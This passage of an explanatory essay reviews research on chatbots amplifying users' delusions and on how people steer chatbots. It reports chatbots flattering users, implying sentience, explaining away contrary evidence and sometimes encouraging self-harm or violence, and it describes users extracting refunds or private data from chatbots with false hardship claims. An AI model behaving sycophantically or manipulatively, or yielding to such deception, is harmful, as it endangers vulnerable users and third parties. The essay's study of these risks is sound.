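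Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. About half the logs included pseudoscientific theories, such as ways to travel faster than light. In 37.5% of messages, chatbots told users that they or their ideas had grand significance, and in 21.2% the chatbots implied that they themselves were sentient. More than 70% of chatbot messages were sycophantic (the paper also gives the figure as more than 80%).

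The researchers found some behavior that resembles isolation. When users brought up evidence against their beliefs, chatbots sometimes explained it away. Some users in these logs also worked hard to stay, which makes leaving look different than it does in an experiment. One had a chatbot write a ritual text to preserve its personality despite the company's safeguards, then pasted the text into new conversations. On average, conversations continued more than twice as long after a message that expressed romantic interest as after other messages.

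Chatbots also responded inconsistently to people in crisis. Moore and colleagues checked by hand 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. Chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4% of these cases, but encouraged or facilitated it in 9.9%. One of the 19 users died by suicide while exchanging messages with a chatbot. Another 82 messages were about violence towards others, and a chart in the paper shows that chatbots encouraged the user in 33.3% of those cases. The paper's text gives 17%, possibly by mistake, since chatbots discouraged violence in 16.7% of cases.

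These figures can't be used to estimate how often chatbot users become delusional. The researchers advertised for people who had come to harm and dropped logs that showed no signs of delusions, which is why all 19 remaining logs contain them.

The logs don't establish a cause either. To do that, researchers would need to compare these users with similar people whose chatbots disagreed with them. Romantic messages may prolong conversations, but people who already tend to have long conversations may also be more likely to turn romantic. Some of the 19 might have become delusional without a chatbot, since people have built delusions around new technologies for at least a century.

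### How common such conversations are

The best available base rates come from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Claude to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's picture of reality, replace the user's moral judgement, or take over decisions that depend on the user's values. They also looked for signs that this had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message Claude had drafted.

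About one conversation in 1,300 (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality. This category includes conversations in which the chatbot confirmed delusions or made up information. About one in 2,100 (0.048%) contained signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief, and about one in 5,600 (0.018%) contained signs that a user had acted against their own values. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three problems, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

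Sharma and colleagues point out that at these rates, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe ones. Those conversations could involve 76,000 people once each, or 7,600 people ten times each. The researchers looked at each conversation separately, so they couldn't tell how many people were involved or whether an influence lasted.

The exact figures are also uncertain. The classifier was within one severity level of human raters more than 95% of the time, but that is a loose standard because severe cases, the most important category, are so rare that mislabelling a few moderate cases as severe could greatly inflate their number. The counts can also be too low, because they miss people who never realise they have adopted a false belief or never return to mention their regret. Other companies' chatbots and users may differ too.

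The conversations give some evidence about whether people can notice the influence. Some users who had sent partners or relatives messages drafted by Claude regretted it at once, saying things like "it wasn't me". Most users who had adopted a distorted belief still held it. In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, people gave a thumbs-up more often than average when they had adopted a distorted belief, and much less often when they had acted against their own values. A company that relies on ratings would therefore probably miss the distorted beliefs, though it would learn about the messages that users regretted.

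There is also some evidence on isolation. In about a quarter of conversations where the user relied on Claude at least moderately, the user's other sources of support had collapsed. But these users may have turned to Claude because they had nobody else.

### Amplifying a delusion and directing a person

A chatbot can amplify a person's beliefs or direct them. Suppose a man tells a chatbot his neighbour is spying on him. The chatbot agrees and finds a sinister meaning in the neighbour's new doorbell. A week later he decides the neighbour is harmless and his dentist is the spy. A chatbot that merely amplifies his beliefs will now find something sinister about the dentist, whereas one that directs him will steer him back to suspecting the neighbour, perhaps because its operator sells security cameras.

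The severe cases look much more like amplification. The users' beliefs ranged from physics to prophecy, as one would expect if users supplied most of the themes. In the Anthropic data, users most commonly sought validation, received it and built on it. The main exception is the belief that the chatbot was sentient, which came up in every log that Moore and colleagues studied. The chatbot encouraged it in all but one. A chatbot may be supplying that idea, but it could be doing so without pursuing any aim, by drawing on the many stories about conscious machines in its training text.

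Chandra and colleagues simulated an ideally rational user talking to a sycophantic chatbot. Even when the chatbot could state only true facts, it could amplify the user's slight suspicion into a firm belief by choosing facts that supported it. Preventing chatbots from making things up would therefore not fully solve the problem, nor would making users more careful.

A chatbot that amplifies what a user says can still do more than repeat it. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) used logs from 19 users, again including members of the Human Line Project, to estimate how users and chatbots influenced each other. In its statistical model, every message that endorses a delusion makes later delusional messages more likely, and this effect fades with each turn. After t turns, a message's effect on the log-odds is proportional to βe^(−λt), where β is the strength of the effect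 and λ is how fast it fades. The effects of repeated messages add up, and the last column below converts the average accumulated effect into a multiple of the odds.

| Route of influence | Strength (β) | Half-life (turns) | Average effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 1.3 times |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 1.5 times |
| User to own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 1.5 times |
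| Chatbot to own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 3.0 times |

Users affect the chatbot strongly but briefly. After two or three turns, the chatbot affects the user more than the user affects it. The largest accumulated effect is the chatbot's influence on itself, which makes sense because a language model continues text that includes its own earlier replies. Starting a new conversation may therefore help, unless the user pastes in the old persona or the service remembers earlier chats.

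A model that included the chatbot's influence on the user fitted the data much better than one that left it out. But this shows only that the chatbot's messages help predict the user's next messages. Something else, such as a sleepless night, could make both the user's and the chatbot's messages more delusional. The labelling may also have inflated the link. The language model that labelled each message was also shown the three messages before it, and a user's "yes, exactly" looks more delusional when the chatbot has just announced a cosmic mission.

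Amplification can be as harmful as direction, and a person who trusts only the chatbot may become just as isolated. But amplification can happen without anyone choosing where the person ends up, so the severe cases don't clearly meet the direction condition.

### What weakens the influence

Telling people that they are dealing with an AI often makes little difference to how persuasive it is. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), written messages shifted people's views on policies by 9.74 points on average. Labelling the author as an AI or a human had no significant effect on persuasion, although 94.6% of those who saw a label believed it. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) reports mixed results. In one experiment, people found arguments less persuasive when they carried an AI label, but in others the label made little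 difference.

Telling people that a chatbot is trying to persuade them seems to reduce its influence more than telling them only that it is an AI. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), the chatbot's persuasive effect stayed at about 13 points when a notice disclosed only that it was an AI, but fell to 6.3 points when the notice also disclosed its intent to persuade. People who saw the second notice argued back more and found the chatbot colder and more manipulative.

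A general warning isn't always enough to protect people from AI persuasion. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), some shoppers were told in advance that a chatbot would promote certain products, which also carried "Sponsored" labels. The paper concluded that these measures did not seem to make the persuasion visible enough. People may also think less of a persuader without resisting it any better. In *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), participants rated a chatbot as less persuasive after a disclosure, with no matching change in how their attitudes moved. The disclosure always came halfway through the session, so tiredness could also explain the lower ratings.

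The DISARM interface, the most extensive intervention, warned users after the chatbot's third reply that the chatbot might be manipulative. From then on, it tagged replies that used emotional, cognitive or social pressure, and users could open a reply to see the relevant phrase, the name of the tactic and the hidden incentive behind it. Among the 488 participants, those with the interface moved 3.3 points towards the chatbot's aim, compared with 15.3 points for those without it.

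Some of this difference may be because people were unwilling to admit that a chatbot they knew was manipulative had changed their minds. The interface also lowered their intention to act on the advice, but less than it lowered their trust in the chatbot's intentions. Most users didn't confront the chatbot about what it was doing. They challenged its motives in only 4.6% of their messages and went along with it in 40.5%.

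Unlike a real warning system, DISARM could also read the chatbot's plan, including which tactic it was about to use. Smith and colleagues tried to detect the tactics from the conversation alone, but their automated classifier hardly agreed with human judges, who agreed only moderately with each other. So the experiment shows that accurate warnings help, but nobody yet has a reliable way to produce them from the text of a conversation.

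It is also unclear whether warnings would help people in the severe cases. The participants in these experiments had no particular reason to defend the chatbot. A user who believes the chatbot is conscious and its makers want to erase it might see a warning from them as further proof.

### Where law and company policy draw the line

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans some manipulative AI even when its influence falls far short of full control. The ban covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The system must aim to materially distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A separate clause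 bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation, with a similar threshold of harm.

The threshold of significant harm excludes a good deal of manipulation. A companion chatbot that makes a woman feel guilty about going to bed may well be manipulating her, but losing half an hour's sleep is hardly significant harm. A chatbot that deceives savers into a ruinous fund is much more likely to meet the threshold. The delusional cases are harder to place because, although the harm may be grave, a court would have to decide whether flattery that emerged from training counts as a purposefully manipulative technique. A chatbot that changed the result of the imaginary referendum would probably escape the ban if it argued openly and honestly.

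Companies set their own thresholds for the models they develop. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes an exploratory "critical capability level" in Google DeepMind's safety framework. It concerns models that somebody could misuse to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in direct conversations, in ways that could lead to severe harm. By contrast, in April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks that its Preparedness Framework tracks and left it to other policies.

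Google DeepMind's threshold is closer to psychological control than Article 5 is, because the word "systematically" implies some reliability. But the threshold concerns misuse, so it fits an operator with a hidden aim much better than a chatbot that feeds a delusion without anyone intending it. The experiments that inform it also measure only single sessions, so a model could pass them and still seriously harm a user who talks to it every night for months.

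## Does emotional manipulation require a target with feelings?

People also try to manipulate chatbots. A customer who wants a refund may tell a company's chatbot that its coldness is making the worst week of his life even worse. Many people would say that he is wasting his time, because a machine can't feel guilty. Their reasoning, which one could call the immunity argument, goes like this:

1. Emotional manipulation works by arousing emotions in its target.
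2. A machine has no emotions.
3. So nobody can emotionally manipulate a machine.

Some people go a step further and conclude that nobody can manipulate a machine at all.

The numbered argument is valid if "emotions" means the same thing in both premises. If it means felt experience, and the chatbot feels nothing, then the customer can't make it feel guilty, though he may still get his refund. The conclusion holds in that narrow sense, but it doesn't follow that the chatbot can't be manipulated at all. A man with no sense of smell won't follow the scent of bread into a bakery, but a false sign promising free bread may still bring him in.

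### What the argument means by "emotions"

If emotions are felt experiences, it is hard to show that emotional manipulation works by arousing them, even in people. A person who feels guilty also notices different things and weighs them differently, and those changes, rather than the feeling itself, could lead her to act.

In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) gives the example of Hansel and Gretel, who have agreed to take turns choosing where to eat. It is Gretel's turn and she wants Lebanese food, but Hansel wants Chinese, so he sulks. Gretel already knows what he wants. He hopes that her sympathy will make his wishes count for more than they should on her turn. Noggle draws on the philosopher Ronald de Sousa, who describes emotions as patterns of salience that affect which facts a person attends to, which conclusions she draws and which options she considers. This explanation doesn't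 depend on what sympathy feels like. A system with no conscious experience could give too much weight to an irrelevant plea in the same way.

Emotional appeals can also work on people without arousing the intended emotion. De Freitas and colleagues studied companion apps that pleaded with departing users, and found that guilt did not explain why people stayed. Many seemed to be just polite. Gretel might likewise give in without feeling any sympathy, because dinner with a sulking man is unpleasant. The premise can be kept if "emotional manipulation" covers only cases where the target feels the emotion, but then the argument has no bearing on whether emotional appeals work.

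The premise that emotional manipulation requires emotions is more plausible if it refers to functional emotions, the internal states that affect behaviour as emotions would. But then whether a particular machine has any is an empirical question that somebody has to investigate. The argument that machines are immune is persuasive largely because it is easy to switch between functional and felt emotions without noticing. Emotional manipulation seems to require emotions because emotions change behaviour, but machines seem to lack emotions because we doubt that they feel anything.

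If "emotions" covers learned responses to emotional language, language models certainly have them. But under that definition, so does a telephone menu that transfers any caller who says "upset", and it would be a stretch to say that the caller had emotionally manipulated the menu.

### A guilt appeal when nothing is felt

Suppose the company allows refunds within 30 days and the customer asks for one on day 45. He falsely claims that his mother has just died, and writes that only something heartless would quote rules at him. The chatbot apologises and pays. Even if it felt nothing, his message could have worked in several ways, and they aren't all the same kind of influence.

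The chatbot may have had instructions to make exceptions in cases of hardship. If so, the customer got his exception through the lie about his mother rather than the reproach, and he deceived the chatbot much as he might have deceived a clerk.

Or the company may have told the chatbot to refund anyone who mentions a bereavement, with no room for judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar case from the philosopher Joel Rudinow. A man who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward convinces a police officer that he is suicidal. The psychiatrist sees through him, but hospital rules force her to admit him at the officer's request. He has tricked the officer but only manoeuvred the psychiatrist. A chatbot with a rigid rule is in the psychiatrist's position, because the customer can exploit the rule without corrupting any judgement.

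The reproach itself may also have triggered the refund as a learned response. This resembles a story Noggle tells about the psychologist B. F. Skinner, whose students supposedly paid attention to him only when he stepped towards the door, until he was lecturing from the hallway. Noggle counts this as manipulation, even though it involves no guilt or pity, because conditioning can give somebody a desire without giving him a reason to have it.

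Finally, the reproach may have produced a functional emotion, something like guilt, that made the customer's wishes weigh too heavily in the decision.

A company could test these explanations by varying the message. If an unemotional statement that someone close to the customer has died gets the refund just as often, the information or the rule is probably responsible. If a reproach that doesn't mention a death also works, the chatbot is responding to emotional language. If the chatbot then becomes more lenient about unrelated requests, a functional emotion becomes more plausible, though a general habit of giving way after complaints could produce a similar result.

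The chatbot gave away the company's money when it issued the refund, even if it was only imitating a guilty person, as some people would say. This makes it different from an actor who plays a remorseful thief and gives back a fake necklace.

It seems reasonable to speak of emotional manipulation when a customer's words influence a chatbot through a functional emotion, as long as nobody takes this to show that the chatbot felt something. If the chatbot is only giving a learned response, it is clearer to say that the customer manipulated it with emotional language. On Noggle's definition an attempt is enough, so a customer who believes that the chatbot can feel guilt, and tries to make it feel unwarranted guilt, acts manipulatively even if it can't feel any.

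### Manipulation through beliefs and desires

In Noggle's account, a manipulator has three "levers": belief, desire and emotion. A target without emotions still has the other two.

Besides lying, a manipulator can draw attention to irrelevant facts, or supply so many of them that the target overlooks the ones that matter. On this account, desires go wrong when they don't match what the target believes she has most reason to do, and a manipulator can cause this by conditioning or temptation. Noggle's example of temptation is Satan reminding the fasting Christ that he could turn stones into bread.

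Deception requires very little in the way of belief, so a machine without feelings can be deceived even if one doubts that it has beliefs or desires. In 2020 the artist Simon Weckert pulled a handcart containing 99 smartphones slowly through Berlin, and Google Maps showed a traffic jam on a nearly empty street. The service had a representation of the traffic that guided its advice to drivers, and Weckert made that representation false. A false representation can send a driver on a detour whether or not it counts as a belief. Similarly, a system that selects actions to reach a goal has something that functions partly like a desire.

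Removing emotion can still prevent some outcomes. Noggle treats it as one case of manipulation when Iago plants misleading evidence and another when he plays on Othello's jealousy. Without jealousy, Othello could still have concluded that his wife was unfaithful, but he might have left her instead of killing her. Whether he would have been safer from manipulators in general depends on what else his emotions did for him.

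### What emotions do for human judgement

The neurologist Antonio Damasio argued that people need emotions to make good decisions. Much of his evidence came from patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a brain region above the eye sockets. *The somatic marker hypothesis* (Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence, 2006) describes a patient known as EVR, or Elliot, who lost this region on both sides because of a brain tumour. He did as well as other people or better on tests of reasoning, memory and even social knowledge, but he couldn't plan ahead, and he chose unsuitable friends and business partners. He and similar patients also had difficulty expressing emotions and experiencing feelings.

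Damasio's explanation is that emotional signals from the body, which he calls somatic markers, label options as promising or dangerous. Someone who gets a sinking feeling about a possible business partner can reject him before weighing the pros and cons. The brain can also simulate the bodily reaction instead of waiting for it. Someone without these signals has to reason about every option, and may struggle to decide or choose one that most people would dismiss at once.

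Damasio's laboratory tested this with the Iowa gambling task. Players start with a $2,000 loan and choose 100 cards from four decks. Each card wins $100 in two of the decks and $50 in the other two, but some cards also carry penalties. In one $100 deck, one card in ten costs $1,250, so ten cards lose $250 overall. In one $50 deck, one card in ten costs $250, so ten cards gain $250 overall. Players don't know any of this in advance.

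In the first experiment, 44 healthy volunteers gradually moved to the $50 decks, while six patients with damage that included the ventromedial region kept preferring the $100 decks. In a later experiment, healthy players began to sweat slightly before choosing a card, and more so before choosing from a bad deck. The patients sweated after wins and losses but not in anticipation. In a third experiment, half the patients worked out which decks were bad and still chose badly. *Decision making in frontotemporal dementia*, a review, reports that patients also did badly when the penalties came first and the rewards later, so a simple craving for quick rewards doesn't explain their choices.

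These results seem to show that people feel their way to a good decision before they understand it, but Dunn and colleagues describe several problems:

- When Maia and McClelland asked healthy players more detailed questions, those who chose well nearly always knew enough about the decks to explain their choices. The sweating could be a result of that knowledge.
- When Tomb and colleagues gave the good decks the larger wins and losses, players sweated more before choosing from the good decks. Sweating may reflect the size of the stakes.
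- Six patients with pure autonomic failure, a disease that prevents many bodily reactions of this kind, did better than healthy players. Patients with spinal cord injuries in the neck did about as well as healthy players.
- Around 20% of healthy adults choose badly in the task, though presumably most of them manage their lives well enough.

Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005) replied in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* that their theory needs emotional signals to assist reasoning, not to precede all conscious knowledge. *Emotion, rationality, and decision-making* similarly notes that critics seem to assume that somatic markers must be unconscious or replace reasoning. Defenders can also say that the brain simulates bodily signals when the real ones are missing. Dunn and colleagues object that this makes the theory very hard to disprove. Colombetti (2008) argues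 in *The Somatic Marker Hypotheses* that part of the trouble is that Damasio's theory is at least two theories. The broader one says that bodily states are necessary for making any decision.

The patients' difficulties are real, but it isn't clear that missing emotional signals cause them. The patients are also a poor guide to machines. Human judgement developed together with emotion, so losing emotion may damage it. A system that never had emotions may do the jobs emotion does in human judgement some other way, or may not do them at all.

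### Whether emotions protect people from manipulation

One of those functions may be doubt. In *A Neuropsychological Test of Belief and Doubt*, Asp, Manzel and colleagues (2012) showed advertisements to 18 patients with ventromedial damage, 21 patients with damage outside the prefrontal cortex, and 10 healthy people. The results come from six of these, which were based on advertisements that American regulators had judged misleading. One described luggage from Mexico as having "American Quality". Participants rated their beliefs from 1 to 7, with low scores meaning that they accepted the misleading claim. The ventromedial patients averaged 3.89, compared with 5.25 for the other patients and 5.10 for the healthy group.

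Three of the advertisements ended with a disclaimer that contradicted the claim. One praised a pain reliever for avoiding the side effects of its rivals, then admitted that it could cause nausea. The ventromedial patients were more credulous about these too, even though the disclaimers gave them the relevant facts (4.54, compared with 5.64 and 5.37). They also reported a stronger intention to buy the products than healthy people did, but the difference between them and the other patients could easily be due to chance.

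Asp and colleagues explain this with the theory that people at first believe whatever they understand, and that the brain must then attach a "false tag" to produce doubt. They think these tags are emotional, similar to Damasio's markers. If they are right, suspicion is partly a feeling, and someone without that feeling would be easier to fool. But they did not measure emotion in this experiment. The experiment shows that damage to one brain region makes people more credulous, and that region does more than process emotion.

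Anger can protect people too. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If she rejects it, neither gets anything. Suppose she is offered £1 out of £10. Rejecting it costs her £1, so if she cared only about money in this one round, she would accept. But anyone who knew this about her could offer her £1 every time, while a player known for angrily rejecting insulting offers would tend to get better ones.

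People with strong psychopathic traits tend to feel less guilt and respond less emotionally. *The Role of Self-Blaming Moral Emotions in Major Depression* reviews one experiment in which people with these traits accepted unfair offers more often than others did, and another in which primary psychopaths, a subtype, were unusually ready to punish. So less emotion doesn't always make people accept unfair treatment.

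Other research, including *Higher Trait Psychopathy Is Associated with Increased Risky Decision-Making*, links psychopathic traits to risky choices. According to *Psychopathy and Decision-Making*, highly psychopathic people also have trouble with reversal learning, the ability to give up a choice after it stops being rewarded. A swindler who pays his victims well at first might exploit this. However, none of these studies tested whether psychopaths are easier to manipulate, and trying to make them feel guilty would presumably work poorly.

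Guilt and disgust may also protect third parties. An accountant may refuse to hide her employer's losses because the idea sickens her, even if she can't answer his argument for doing it. An unemotional accountant who judged arguments only on their apparent merits would need to find the flaw in his argument before refusing.

These protections don't have to be feelings. A bank's fraud filter blocks unusual payments without feeling uneasy, and a program can reject every ultimatum offer below £3 without being angry. So a machine without emotions need not be gullible, but its designers have to build in something that serves the same purpose as suspicion. If they accept the immunity argument, they may wrongly conclude that this is unnecessary.

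### Manipulating a machine or tampering with it

A critic could accept that people can steer machines and still deny that this is manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a pilot manipulates a plane's controls in a sense that implies nothing bad. When we accuse someone of manipulating a person, we often mean that he has treated her like a device. Shlomo Cohen even includes the metaphor of operating someone as a mechanism in the concept of manipulation. If manipulation means treating a person as a machine, then someone who operates a machine is only using it, or tampering with it if he has no permission.

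Massimo Renzo's account makes this objection more precise. He argues that a manipulator turns the target's own capacity to respond to reasons against her. A chatbot may have no reasons of its own. It has no interest in keeping the refund money, and it never chose the company's policy.

One reply is that tampering and manipulation differ functionally even in a machine. Suppose a bank's chatbot decides which hardships justify a higher credit limit. An intruder could break into the database and change a customer's limit, or the customer could get the chatbot to raise it by inventing a medical emergency. The intruder bypasses the chatbot's procedure for weighing considerations, while the customer relies on that procedure to understand his story and mistakenly accept it. A plane's controls don't weigh considerations, so the pilot has no such procedure to exploit.

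The two attacks also need different defences. The bank can stop the intruder with a better password, but it has to improve the chatbot's judgement, require evidence or limit what the chatbot may decide to stop the customer.

In place of reasons of the chatbot's own, this reply uses the standards of its task, such as which customers qualify for an exception, and counts a departure from those standards as a mistake. The critic can say that the standards belong to the bank, which seems right. But human employees also apply standards they neither chose nor care about, and a liar can still manipulate them into applying those standards wrongly. Unlike the chatbot, an employee has a life and purposes outside the job. This matters a great deal to whether the liar has wronged her, but not to how he got what he wanted.

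There is no sharp line between tampering and manipulation. Somebody who holds a candle under a thermostat to keep the heating off has supplied false evidence, but the thermostat does so little with it that the word "manipulation" seems out of place. The word fits better the more considerations a system takes into account and the more ways it can weigh them wrongly. Somebody who directly altered a language model's internal activity to produce functional guilt would be tampering with it, even though a guilt trip might produce the same state. But philosophers who write about free will also call the reprogramming of a human mind "manipulation", so the word alone can't settle which cases are tampering and which are manipulation.

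### Whether steering a machine wrongs it

An attempt to steer a target can fail and still wrong it, or succeed without wronging it. A man who tries to make his sister feel guilty may wrong her even if she laughs and ignores him. The customer may steer the chatbot into giving him a refund without wronging it.

Most explanations of why manipulation is wrong require the target to be more than a system that someone can steer. If manipulation is wrong because it harms the target, the target must have interests. If it is wrong because it undermines autonomy, the target must be able to direct its own life. If it is wrong because it treats persons as things, the target must be a person. Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some independent right, in which case a chatbot would need rights. Noggle's more recent view, that manipulation is bad because mistakes are bad,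 applies most easily to machines because a chatbot can make mistakes, though a mistake such as granting an unwarranted refund may be bad only for the company.

Feelings matter much more to whether manipulating a language model wrongs it than to whether the tactic works. If a model could suffer from guilt, a guilt trip might hurt it, and saving the price of a pair of shoes would not justify that. A state that functions like an emotion isn't enough to show that a model can suffer. A lack of feelings wouldn't settle the question for everyone either, since some philosophers think that having goals of its own could be enough to give a system interests. Whether any current system has feelings or goals of its own is unsettled.

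Manipulating an AI system can harm people outside the conversation, whether or not the system has feelings. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) describes the "abuse" of an AI system as using its capabilities to commit crimes, and explicitly not as the kind of mistreatment a person or an animal can suffer. It adds that someone can manipulate a system just by interacting with it, even by accident and without technical knowledge. A man wrongs his former wife if he invents a family emergency to get a bank's chatbot to reveal her new address.

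## How an agent without emotions can be steered

People can steer an agent that has no emotions, even if it never makes a mistake in its reasoning. Economists and philosophers have shown this for an idealised agent that has only beliefs and goals. Its beliefs are probabilities, and its goals are numbers for how much it values each outcome. It takes the action with the highest expected value, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. The agent has no guilt, fear or affection, so influence that works on it can't depend on emotion.

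Real language models are much less tidy than the idealised agent, and only experiments can show how they respond to the same tactics. The idealised agent is still useful because it separates four channels of influence: evidence someone designed, evidence someone selected, inconsistent preferences, and threats.

### How evidence changes a probability

Suppose the agent buys used vans for a delivery firm, and one van in five has a bad gearbox. The odds that a given van has one are therefore 1 to 4. On a test drive the gearbox grinds, which happens with 80% of bad gearboxes and 10% of sound ones. The noise is eight times as likely if the gearbox is bad, and this figure is called the likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability, multiplies the old odds by the likelihood ratio:

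new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The new odds are 1/4 × 8 = 2, or 2 to 1, a probability of about 67%. Counting vans gives the same answer. Out of 100 vans, 16 of the 20 with bad gearboxes grind, and so do 8 of the 80 with sound ones, so 16 of the 24 grinding vans have bad gearboxes.

If several pieces of evidence are independent, the agent multiplies its odds by each likelihood ratio in turn. The rule covers how the agent uses evidence but not who supplies it.

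### A test designed to convict

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) use a courtroom example in *Bayesian Persuasion* to show how far one person can steer another who reasons perfectly. A prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible. He and the judge both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge considers wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals equally bad, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 50%.

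If nobody investigates, the judge acquits everyone and is right 70% of the time. If the prosecutor investigates thoroughly enough to remove all doubt, the judge convicts the 30% of defendants who are guilty and is always right. The prosecutor decides which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, but the law requires him to report the full results honestly. His best choice is a test that flags every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent.

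Out of 100 defendants, the test flags 30 guilty people and 30 innocent ones, and clears the other 40. A flagged defendant is therefore guilty with a probability of exactly 50%, and the judge convicts. She convicts 60 people even though she knows that only 30 of the 100 are guilty. (If convicting on a tie seems like cheating, the prosecutor can flag 29 innocent people instead and get 59 convictions.)

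The judge has reasoned correctly. She knows the prosecutor chose the test to get convictions, and 50% is the right probability of guilt for a flagged defendant. She is also right as often as she was without the test, since she convicts 30 guilty people and acquits 40 innocent ones. But she now sends 30 innocent people to prison, whereas without the test she let 30 guilty people go free.

The prosecutor can't change the judge's average belief. She puts the probability of guilt at 0% in 40 cases and at 50% in 60 cases, which averages out to the 30% she started with. He gains because she acquits at 30% just as she does at 0%. He loses nothing by convincing her that 40 people are certainly innocent, and taking them out raises the probability for the other 60 to 50%, which is enough for her to convict. If she instead fined people in proportion to their probability of guilt, no test could raise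 the average fine.

Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that a car salesman might similarly tell some customers that a car is wrong for them, because his frankness makes the others just confident enough to buy.

It is doubtful that the prosecutor has manipulated the judge. Nothing is hidden from her and she has no faulty beliefs, so the hidden-influence and faulty-state definitions don't fit. Klenk's definition does fit, because the prosecutor chose the test only for the number of convictions it would bring. He hasn't coerced her, since she remains free to acquit.

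The judge can be steered even though she knows the sender's incentives, but independent evidence helps her. Suppose she has her own witness, who correctly identifies 60% of guilty defendants and 60% of innocent ones. If she convicts only flagged defendants whom the witness also considers guilty, she convicts 18 of the 30 guilty people and 12 of the 30 innocent people who were flagged, and is right in 76 cases instead of 70.

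If the prosecutor knows about the witness in advance, his best option is to flag only 20 innocent people. Each person he flags then has a 60% probability of being guilty, which is high enough for the judge to convict whatever the witness says. The judge's verdict is right in 80 cases out of 100. The witness never changes a verdict, but his presence forces the prosecutor to design a more accurate test.

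The judge can also commit to a higher standard. If she convicts only when guilt is at least 90% likely, the prosecutor can flag only about three innocent people along with the 30 guilty ones. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that if she can commit to acquitting whenever she has any doubt, he will reveal everything. The drawback is that she must then acquit a defendant who is 80% likely to be guilty, even though she would rather convict. If she requires certainty and no test can provide it, she will acquit everyone.

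### Evidence selected from a larger set

All this assumes that the prosecutor reports every result. Major medical journals, for example, enforce a similar rule by requiring researchers to register a clinical trial before they enrol any patients, which makes it harder to hide a disappointing trial. Without such a rule, it is much easier to mislead an agent by choosing which results to pass on.

Suppose an agent that writes briefings for a town council starts with even odds that a higher minimum wage would do little harm to employment. Ten towns have tried the policy, and there is a study of each. In five towns employment held up, which is twice as likely if the policy does little harm as if it does more, so each of these studies has a likelihood ratio of 2. In the other five employment fell, and each of those studies has a ratio of 1/2. If the studies are independent, their combined ratio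 is 2⁵ × (1/2)⁵ = 1, and the agent stays at even odds.

Now suppose that a chatbot working for a campaign group shows the agent only the five favourable studies. The agent multiplies its odds by 2⁵ and arrives at 32 to 1, a probability of 97%. Every study is real and the arithmetic is correct, but the agent has treated the five studies as if nobody had picked them. What it ought to conclude depends on what it knows about the selection:

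| What the agent knows | Odds that the policy is harmless | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the selection | 32 to 1 | 97% |
| There are ten studies, and the chatbot shows five favourable ones whenever it can | 4.3 to 1 | 81% |
| There are ten studies, and the chatbot has shown all the favourable ones | 1 to 1 | 50% |

The middle row assumes that a study comes out favourable two times in three if the policy is harmless and one time in three if it isn't. The agent learns only that at least five of the ten studies were favourable. The probability of at least five is 92% if the policy is harmless and 21% if it isn't, a likelihood ratio of about 4.3.

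The tobacco industry used selection of this kind on a large scale. In 1954 its research committee sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers a pamphlet that emphasised research favourable to smoking. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner built a computer model of this strategy in *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018). In the model, scientists choose between a familiar treatment that works half the time and a new one that works slightly more often. They try whichever they think is better, share their results, and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Policy makers start out sceptical of the new treatment. They hear from some of the scientists and from a propagandist, who passes on real results but only those that favour the old treatment.

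In many versions of the model, all the scientists became more than 99% confident that the new treatment was better, while the policy makers became nearly certain that it was worse. Without the propagandist, the policy makers' beliefs lagged only slightly behind the scientists'. Policy makers who listened to more scientists were harder to deceive.

In Weatherall and colleagues' paper, the policy makers take each result at face value, sometimes count the same result twice, and make no allowance for the propagandist's motives. The paper describes them as updating rationally on all the evidence they have, which is true only in a narrow sense. An agent that knew the propagandist's strategy could do much better.

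An agent that knows a sender's incentives can learn even from the sender's silence. Suppose every van seller has an inspection report that he can hide but can't forge. Sellers with excellent reports show them, so the agent lowers its estimate of the vans whose sellers stay silent. That gives sellers with good reports a reason to show theirs, then sellers with average reports, until only those with the worst reports still hide them. Economists call this unravelling. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (2008) examines how rational buyers respond when sellers withhold such information.

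However, *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* points out that unravelling breaks down when the buyer doesn't know what the seller knows. Suppose half the vans are bad and only 60% of sellers, whether their vans are good or bad, had them inspected. Sellers show good reports and hide bad ones. When a seller shows no report, the probability that the van is bad rises from 50% to 71%. It doesn't reach 100% because the buyer can't distinguish sellers who are hiding a bad report from honest sellers who never had an inspection.

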